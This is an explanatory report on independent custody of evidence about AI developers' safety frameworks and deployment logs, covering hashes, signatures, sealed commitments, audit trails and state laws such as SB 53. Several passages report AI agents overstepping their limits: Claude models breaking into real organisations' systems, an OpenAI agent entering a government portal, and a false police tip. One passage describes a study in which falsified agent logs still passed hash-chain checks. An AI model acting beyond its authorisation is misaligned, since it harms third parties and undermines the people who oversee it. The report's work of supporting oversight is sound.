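# Independent custody of evidence about AI developers' safety commitments and deployments

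## What has to be proved, and who could hold the proof

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish commitments about how they will manage the systems' risks. They also operate the computers that run the systems, so they hold most of the records that would show whether they kept those commitments. Under independent custody, a third party would keep copies or digital fingerprints of both the commitments and the records, in a form that makes later tampering detectable. A regulator, a court or an injured person could then check the developer's account against evidence that the developer cannot secretly change.

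Some of these statements are now legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds laws and bills in several other states converging on the same requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful about the design, in which developers disclose evidence and government bodies check it. In both accounts, the developer initially holds the evidence.

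### Promise, deployment and knowledge

After an AI system does harm, or someone suspects that its developer broke a promise, three facts matter: what the developer had promised at the time, what it had deployed, and what it knew.

Promises can be hard to interpret even when they are public. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied any violation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to the safety report released with the model, which limited the extra safeguards to models that combine high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Even perfect custody of both documents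 would not settle what the framework meant, but it would establish which words the framework contained on release day and whether the narrower reading was older than the release.

Everyone involved can also be wrong about what was running. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The published account relies on Anthropic's own transcripts, though the company was in talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about a review that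 would include access to all of them.

Proving what a developer knew is mostly a matter of proving when it knew. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it should have told the government sooner. The August date is awkward for the company because it implies a delay of at least four weeks, and presumably only the company's own records could have supplied it. Lawsuits can also depend on what a developer knew. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA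 state courts* (2025) summarises claims that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in its complaint that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous. OpenAI probably holds the documents that would confirm or refute these allegations.

### The filter example

An invented case illustrates the same problems. On 1 March, a developer publishes version 3 of its safety framework, in which it promises to run an outbound network filter on every deployment of its coding agent. The filter is software that blocks connections to addresses outside an approved list. On 10 June, the filter is off from 12:00 to 18:00. At 14:20, an agent damages the servers of a company that is not the developer's customer.

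The damaged company's own server logs may show a connection, a time and what broke. They do not show that a filter should have been running, or that it was off. The company can read the framework, but the developer's website may by then carry a later version. The company also cannot tell whether anyone at the developer had noticed the outage by 14:20, which is perhaps the fact a court would most like to know. It has no contract with the developer, and so no agreed right to ask for any of this.

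### The records and the parties

A *safety commitment* is a developer's statement of what it will do about risk, made in a published framework, a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) or a pledge to a government. A *deployment record* covers the model version, settings, safeguards in force, inputs, outputs, actions and incidents. No separate record shows what the developer knew. Some evidence of this appears in the deployment record's incident entries, and some in emails and minutes that a custody scheme would not routinely capture.

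A good deployment record may not exist when someone asks for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. According to the paper, in many present deployments that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads, and some organisations never captured it.

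The *developer* makes the commitment and runs or supplies the system. An *auditor* examines the developer and reaches a judgement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify safety claims using deep access to confidential information, because outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". A *custodian* keeps records, or fingerprints of them, without judging anyone's conduct. A *regulator* enforces public rules, and a *claimant* brings a legal claim. The claimant may be a customer, a third party such as the company in the filter example, or a public body such as Florida's.

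Regulators and claimants often begin with whatever the developer chooses to tell them. A Claude model sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, and the police learned of it from Anthropic in October. They then found the tip in the site's own records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission also learned of the group of incidents that included this one through Anthropic's disclosure, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The injured party may well hold a second record that confirms the event, but it may not know to look for it, and that record will rarely show why a safeguard failed.

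### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and moving one comma gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from the hash to the file. Suppose a custodian receives the hash of framework version 3 on 1 March. If the developer later produces a document and calls it version 3, anyone can hash that document and compare the two hashes. But if a file can contain only "filter on" or "filter off", an outsider can hash both phrases and see which one matches, so the developer has to add a secret random value before hashing.

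A *digital signature* shows that somebody with a particular secret key signed an exact file. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to share. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check using the file and the public key. The signature does not show that the file's contents are true. It also does not show when the file was signed, since the signer can type any date into it. In September our developer could write a new log for 10 June, showing the filter on all day, and sign it, and the signature would verify. Somebody who had received a hash of the original log in June could detect the substitution.

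### What makes a record good evidence

*Integrity* means that the record has not changed since it was made, and *authenticity* means that it comes from the source it names. Hashes and signatures protect both well, provided that an outsider holds the hash and nobody has stolen the key. But a record can have both properties and still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this by tampering with aider, a program that runs an AI model on coding tasks and writes the log. They added a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the one before, and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

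*Completeness* means that everything that should have been recorded was recorded. A tamper-evident log can reveal that someone removed an entry from a sealed sequence, but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. Some descriptions of these logs, including one in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), say that gaps will be detectable, which is true only of removed entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed case. An agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, and only the records of the mail gateway, a separate system, show that there was a fourth.

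*Availability* means that the person who needs the record can get it in time and in usable form. News organisations suing OpenAI over copyright first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT logs the company had preserved, then accepted 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that keyword searches picked out, and it took rulings from two judges to compel the whole sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Law360) reports that the publishers have since accused the company of deleting logs and concealing its search tools. OpenAI denies breaching a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The publishers are large organisations with substantial legal teams, and a small firm with broken servers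 could hardly fight on that scale.

A record also needs *a clear link to the disputed fact*, which even a sound record can lack. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined old copies of the portal's code at the Internet Archive. The code sent visitors to an entrance that needed no password, so there may have been no hack. The archive was in effect an accidental custodian, independent of both sides, but its copies could not show what the agent did on the portal. In a September email to the agency, quoted in Information Age, OpenAI described a model that got the server to carry out instructions and wrote a small test file to it, which sounds like more than reading an open page.

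Zhao and colleagues suggest building the link in advance. They define a claim as checkable once it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In the filter example, the claim might name version 3 of the policy, cover every deployment of the coding agent on 10 June, rely on the filter's status log and an independent network log, and count any minute of downtime on any deployment as a breach. The injured company needs only one authenticated exception to show that the promise was broken, while the developer needs records covering every deployment to show that it was kept. If a necessary record is missing, it may be impossible to tell whether the developer kept the promise.

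Cryptography mainly helps verify integrity and authenticity. Structures such as the Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, also make it possible to prove with little computation that a log contains a particular entry. But cryptography cannot recover an event that nobody recorded or force a company to hand over a file.

### Four ways to hold the evidence

The developer can keep everything. An auditor can keep reports, working papers and whatever it copied during an examination. A custodian can hold a full copy of the records, or only their fingerprints while the developer keeps the content. The differences between these arrangements matter when the developer has a reason to wish the log of 10 June were different.

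| Arrangement | Who has the content of the log | If the developer later edits it | If the developer later deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-held | The developer | Probably nothing outside the company reveals the edit | The content is gone |
| Auditor-held | The developer, plus the auditor for anything it copied | The auditor's copy reveals the edit, if the auditor took one | The auditor's copy survives, if it covers that day |
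| Full copy at a custodian | The developer and the custodian | The custodian's copy reveals the edit and preserves the original | The custodian's copy survives |
| Fingerprints at a custodian | The developer | The hash no longer matches, but the original content may be lost | The hash remains as a sign that a file existed |

The two rows for custodians apply only if the log was deposited before it was edited. A log that reaches the custodian on 11 June could already have been edited.

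Auditor-held evidence is likely to be patchy for a case like this, since an auditor who visited in May has no record of six hours in June. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring. Full custody does best in the table but requires the most of everybody. The custodian would hold trade secrets and users' conversations, which makes it a target for theft, and someone would have to check its own controls. Fingerprints avoid nearly all of that exposure, but the claimant still depends on the developer to produce the content. A hash without its file supports an argument about missing evidence but doesn't show what the evidence contained.

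Moving a record to a new keeper also doesn't change who wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found that in every one, only the software driving the agent wrote the record. If the developer's software wrongly logged the filter as on at 14:20, a custodian would preserve the error. Exposing it would take a second record from something the software does not control, such as a network gateway or the damaged company's servers.

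## Fixing what a developer promised, and when

The first step in the filter example is to establish the exact wording of the developer's framework on 10 June, because the logs can only be judged against what it promised then. Three US states have passed laws that require large developers to publish such a framework, which solves part of the problem.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 came first. Its publication duties, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, apply to a "large frontier developer", roughly a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its own website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic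 risk, the measures that follow, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company chooses what to promise within those topics.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

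The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats all three duties almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York require nearly identical frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter to a court reviewing a vague framework.

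| Law | Framework duty applies from | Does anyone outside the company receive the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The law does not require it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Only if the state's new oversight office makes a rule requiring it |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 (the act itself takes effect a year earlier) | An annual auditor may read the full text, but the developer may forbid copying |

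California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). The New York signature followed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and the Illinois signature on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). For now, only California's framework duty is in force.

The 30-day rule leaves a gap between when a developer changes a promise and when it must publish the change. Suppose our developer decides on 1 June to exempt maintenance periods from its filter promise, and publishes version 4 on 30 June. On 10 June the website still shows version 3, but the developer will say that version 4 already governed its conduct. None of the three provisions requires a change to be published before it takes effect. The developer might even have decided on 12 June and backdated the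 document. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the California law does not define "material modification", so a developer could treat the exemption as a clarification and publish no justification.

Publication on the developer's own website is not independent custody, because the developer runs the server, can replace the file, and writes the date on it. None of the three laws requires the developer to keep earlier versions online. The problem is worse for redacted passages, since the developer may hold the only unredacted copy and could alter it before a court asked to see it.

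### Texts that keep changing

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety framework, lists nine versions between 19 September 2023 and 8 July 2026, five of them from 2026.

Some small changes in wording altered what the company had promised. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its "ASL-3" security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, had to stop. The earlier footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The new one excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision on its updates page, but whether the promised security covered theft by a sophisticated employee depends on which footnote applied.

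Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, changed the policy's central promise. In version 2.2 (2025), the company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone because, it argues, if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It kept some commitments that apply only when competitors are doing the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a research centre, say they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as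 an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Someone with a complaint about January 2026 needs version 2.2, because any later version would give the wrong standard.

Version 3.0 set one threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling researchers' productivity. These differ because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. Version 3.1 resolved the ambiguity on 2 April by adopting the first meaning. For the five weeks before that, the published threshold could be read either way, and even a perfect copy of version 3.0 would preserve both readings. The threshold has since changed again. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list updates to it and to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

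OpenAI's equivalent, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. The company had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk. Under the revision, Fortune (2025) reported, it would consider releasing a "high" risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI presented the new risk levels as a clarification, with two thresholds that each trigger specific commitments.

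It isn't always obvious which document contains the promise. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy deliberately avoids the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. A claimant who archived only the better-known policy could therefore miss the document that carries the legal duty.

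### What an archive could not settle about GPT-5.3-Codex

Both sides of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute agree that OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was its first such launch and that it was activating the associated safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project's allegation concerns safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Under OpenAI's narrower reading, a model needs these safeguards only if it has long-range autonomy (the company's term for working independently over long periods). OpenAI told Nolan that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests or in internal experts' judgement, and also said that it has no definitive way to measure it.

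The Midas Project answers that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI cannot prove this one falls short. It adds that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

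Even with timestamped copies of both documents, a court would have to decide whether a company can narrow a framework through a system card. SB 53's rule on material modifications did not apply if the card only explained the promise, but presumably did if the card changed it. The court would also have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, because the duty depends on that ability under OpenAI's reading. OpenAI itself cannot reliably test for it, and when it revised the framework in 2025, it listed the ability among the areas for which it was still developing evaluations.

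The same framework was in dispute again by July. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that an unreleased model in use inside OpenAI appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must put certain safeguards in place before continuing development. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone who wants to judge the July allegation fairly will need the text from before the rewrite.

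### The White House commitments of 2023

Before any of these laws, developers made promises to governments that were even harder to check. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to find out whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments.

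The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. For each pair, they searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every pair independently and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. A score of 1 meant that the company's own documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

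The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where eleven companies got nothing. (The paper gives the average there as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

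A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights well and have good security reasons for saying little about it. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks on marking AI-made audio and images, several of them because they made no such models. Other pledges were too vague to judge. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for partnering with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues also mention that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. An independent archive would have helped with that problem, but not with vague pledges.

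The scores describe companies and models only as they stood at the end of 2024. The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and come with public evidence of compliance. California has since acted on part of this by requiring the framework to cover weight security and each new model's transparency report to summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil the framework. Illinois will also require those summaries in machine-readable form. But no state has told developers how precise a commitment must be.

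### Who keeps copies now

Developers keep their own archives. Anthropic's updates page links to its older versions, some with the changes marked. Such an archive is useful evidence against the company that publishes it, which can hardly disown it, but much weaker evidence in the company's favour, because the company could have edited it.

A web archive, such as the Internet Archive, stores what a server delivered at a recorded moment. If it captured version 3 of our developer's framework on 4 March, the text existed by then. If it captured version 2 on 27 February, the change happened between the two dates. If captures on 8 June and 12 June both show version 3, it was probably still online on 10 June, but another version could have briefly replaced it. Captures also don't show a version that the company had adopted internally but not yet published.

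Policy trackers visit pages repeatedly and flag differences. ConductAtlas (2026) lists two captures of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page, from 21 July and 11 August 2026, each with a time and a hash. Only a list of featured news articles on the page changed between the captures, but the hashes differ and the tracker's summary describes the framework as updated. A hash of a whole web page is therefore a poor test of whether a policy has changed. To prove something about the policy, a tracker should hash the policy document separately. Readers must also trust the tracker, which could replace a text and its hash together unless somebody else had received the hash when the page was captured.

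Researchers and evaluators collect these documents too. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in 2023. METR collects companies' frontier safety policies. A stored copy is evidence that an outside organisation had the text and attributed it to the company. If a collection only links to the company's website, it provides no evidence of the earlier text once the file there changes.

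None of these archives can capture a passage that the developer never published.

### Sealing a confidential promise

A developer may have good reasons to keep part of a promise secret. For example, a list of the addresses the filter lets through would help an attacker. The developer can still fix the wording by depositing a *sealed hash*, which cryptographers call a commitment.

The developer first generates a random value *r*, say 256 bits long, and joins it to the document *D*. It then computes the hash *c* = H(*r* ‖ *D*), where H is a function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means "followed by", and sends only *c* to the custodian, who records the date. If a dispute arises, the developer hands over *D* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*. To pass off a different document *D*′, the developer would have to find some *r*′ for which H(*r*′ ‖ *D*′) also equals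 *c*, and there is no known practical way to do that.

The random value matters most when few wordings are possible. Suppose the developer promises to withdraw the agent if its failure rate on a safety test exceeds a certain whole-number percentage, and only that percentage is secret. Without *r*, a competitor could find it by hashing all 101 candidates in well under a second. With *r*, the competitor would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ random values. The developer must keep *r* safe, because if it loses *r* it can no longer prove which document it sealed.

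Joshua Kroll and co-authors brought this technique into the legal debate in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article about decisions made by computer. They proposed that an agency or company commit cryptographically to its decision rule before applying it, so that overseers could later confirm that it had used the same rule throughout. Further proofs could show that a particular decision followed from the rule. The technique suits safety promises less well, because somebody still has to interpret a promise written in English, while a decision rule can be a program with a definite output for each input.

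Our developer could also cheat by depositing three sealed hashes on 1 March: one for a promise with no exceptions, one for a promise that exempts maintenance, and one for a promise that covers only paying customers. If the filter is off during maintenance on 10 June, the developer can reveal the second document and keep quiet about the others. The hash will match and the date will be genuine. Each hash fits only one document, but that doesn't show that the developer made only one promise.

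The custodian can prevent this by controlling the number of deposits. It could open a single slot for "confidential annex to framework version 3", accept one hash for it, and record any replacement as a dated new version. If it accepts several hashes, it could require the developer to open all of them in a dispute. The developer might still leave different hashes with different custodians. Printing the hash in the public framework, next to the description of the redaction that the state laws already require, would address this. Every reader would then have the same hash, and the developer could not choose another one later. None of the three laws requires this step, though it would take the developer almost no work.

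Two weaknesses remain. The custodian cannot tell what document a hash represents, so it could be holding the hash of a blank page. Depositing a hash also does not oblige anyone to reveal the document, so a regulator or court would still need the power to demand *D* and *r*.

### Writing a promise that someone can check

A checkable commitment names the system it covers, sets a measurable condition, gives a date or period, and states its exceptions. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest evaluations three days past the three-month interval its policy allowed. An outsider with two reliable timestamps could have found that lapse. The policy also mentioned a safety buffer defined by a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic said that its evaluations in one area had not been explicitly designed to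 establish it. Better records would not have helped an outsider check the buffer, because Anthropic's techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of its former goals, contains a more recent example. In a goal dated 19 February 2026, the company said that by 1 January 2027 it would have an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in its filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The method would have to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. The goal specified a system, a deadline and a comparison, but the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". That leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic itself decided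 whether the test was met. It also describes its roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments.

The filter promise in version 3 would also benefit from more precise wording. "Every deployment of the coding agent" might or might not include internal tests, and a developer could argue that a filter under repair is still "running". A better text would say that from 1 March all outbound traffic from every copy of the agent, including in internal tests, passes through the filter. It would count the filter as off in any minute when traffic bypasses it, except during maintenance that is announced in advance and lasts no more than ten minutes. Six hours with the filter off on 10 June would breach that promise on any reading.

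The developer has little incentive to write it that way. Under all three laws, the developer chooses the wording of its promise and can be penalized for breaking it, so a vague promise is safer for the company than a precise one.

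## Recording what was deployed, and showing that nothing is missing

Once the wording of the promise is settled, the injured company has to show that the filter was off when the agent reached its servers. Whether it can do so depends on what the developer's systems recorded at 14:20 and whether they recorded everything.

### The entry for 14:20

Suppose one of the developer's customers asks the coding agent to clear out some old test servers. The request reaches a gateway, the server through which all traffic to and from the agent is supposed to pass. The gateway forwards it to an inference server, a machine that runs the model, and the model replies with a proposed command and an address. The agent's software checks the command against its rules and runs it. Because the filter is off, the command goes out to an address not on the approved list and deletes another company's files. A recorder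 at the gateway records these facts in one entry, computes the entry's hash and writes both to disk.

| Field | Entry for 14:20 on 10 June |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:20:07 UTC, by the gateway's clock |
| Sequence number | 48,213 |
| Model | Version name, plus the hash of the weights file |
| Configuration | Hash of the system prompt, tool list and settings |
| Safeguard state | Outbound filter off since 12:00:00; last tested at 14:20:00 |
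| Input and output | Sealed hashes of the customer's request and the model's reply |
| Tool action | Delete command sent to 203.0.113.40; rule check passed; 1,912 files deleted |
| Responsible | Agent's service account; network duty manager for the filter |

The developer keeps the request and the reply in a separate encrypted store so it can send the entry to a custodian without exposing the customer's data.

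This case depends on the safeguard field, which is easy to get wrong. If the recorder copies the filter's status from a configuration file, the entry will read "on" even when the filter has crashed. In Anthropic's July incidents, the written instructions were likewise wrong about the network. A better recorder would try to reach a forbidden address every minute and log whether the attempt failed. The model field has a similar weakness, since the hash identifies the file the software was supposed to load. Proving which model actually ran takes other techniques.

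The last field needs to name a person, or at least a role that the company can match to a person. Existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that they cannot show who is legally responsible for it.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller entry for agents that take thousands of actions in a row. It has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rule checks, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the information and environment the agent was working with, the code versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. Recording the proposal separately from the execution helps investigators locate a fault. If the model proposed the right address but the surrounding software sent the command to the wrong one, the software caused the damage.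 The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log it. Investigators would therefore need another source to learn why the agent chose a particular action.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search on the structured field returned only that one. The comparison was with plain text logs, not a commercial logging product, which would presumably have done better.

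### The decisions behind the entry

The entry shows that the filter was off, but not why or who agreed to it. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to link technical events to human decisions. It covers a model's whole life, from choosing training data to responding to incidents. Software automatically records events such as the start of a training run, a completed deployment, a changed setting or a triggered safeguard. Staff add three kinds of entry to the same log: approvals, risk waivers (permission to depart from a standard control within stated limits) and attestations, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. Each of these staff entries records who made the decision and why, the model or deployment it covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

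All entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an investigator can retrieve everything about one deployment in chronological order. For our developer, the investigator might find a waiver at 11:40 allowing the filter to be off for maintenance until 12:30, a settings change at 12:00, and an alert at 13:05 that the filter was still off. The alert would be the most damaging entry, because it would be evidence that somebody at the company could have known about the outage more than an hour before the harm. Without the waiver, the settings change would look unauthorised. The design also allows stricter rules for riskier systems, such as requiring an approval in the log before any deployment.

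Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version, in which staff enter decisions through a command-line tool. A valid entry can still be of little use. One in the sample log registers a public dataset with the version given as "latest", the licence as "unknown" and the responsible party as "Data Eng". A reader a year later could not tell which version that was or which engineer had registered it. The entry is only an illustration, but people filling in forms under pressure will write much the same. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank in their mortgage example would still have to interview its staff.

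### Where capture can happen

| Capture point | What a recorder there can capture | Who could falsify or skip an entry |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | The request sent and the reply received | The user, or the developer if its app writes the log |
| Gateway | Requests, replies, tool actions and filter tests | The developer, by altering the recorder or routing traffic around it |
| Inference server | The model file loaded and the model's exact input and output | The developer or its hosting company, for example by starting another server with logging off |

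The customer's device would hold the request from 10 June but nothing about the filter. The inference server would hold the proposed command but not its effect on the other company's files. The gateway has the best coverage of an agent's actions, and Bindschaedler and colleagues put their recorder there, but it would miss an engineer who connects directly to the inference server. If the filter and the recorder are parts of one program, switching off the filter may also switch off the recorder, leaving the log empty for the six hours the filter was off.

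Using several recorders is better than relying on one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that combines evidence from the network, the identity system, the machine the agent runs on and the data it touches into a single record for each decision. A combined record suits a company reconstructing its own incident. In a dispute, the separate originals are also worth keeping, preferably under different administrators, because one person could alter the combined record before anyone else had its hash.

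### What survives a crash

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory before storing it on disk. If the machine loses power before then, the data is lost. So if an agent deleted a company's files and the machine then crashed, the only record of the command could be lost.

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) builds a recorder that checks each request against a policy, logs the decision and then sends the calling software a reply allowing or refusing the request. That reply is the acknowledgment point. If the recorder sends it before the record is safely on disk, a crash can erase the record of a decision that the software has already acted on. The recorder has a fast mode, which does not wait for the disk, and two slower modes that do. In every mode, it returns a signed receipt that contains the request's identifier and the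 record's sequence number and states whether the record was safely stored.

Beshane measured the cost of waiting on one Apple computer, with four processes sending requests at once.

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not yet on disk | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, safely on disk | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

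Adding processes did not increase throughput, because they all had to wait for the next number in a single sequence. With eight processes, the median delay was about 32 milliseconds. A 16-millisecond delay before a command would hardly slow a coding agent, and 242 records per second is about 21 million a day. A popular chatbot would probably need many sequences running in parallel, and anyone checking its records would have to know how many there were.

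If a write fails, Beshane's program stops accepting requests. This prevents a gap in the numbering, but a full disk could halt the service. After a crash, the program discards a half-written final record, and it does not start if an earlier record is damaged or a number is missing. Recovering 100,000 records took just under a second. The program takes the model's name, the user's name and the time from the calling software without checking them. An earlier paper on the same system reported performance that its released code did not reproduce, and Beshane wrote the new one partly to correct that, so other claims of logging with almost no effect on performance deserve some suspicion.

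The Flight Recorder's overhead is also modest. It took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. It seals events in batches and posts each batch's fingerprint to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that the developer cannot rewrite. At the prices the paper assumes, and with 100 events in a batch, posting the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of records could be waiting for the next posting.

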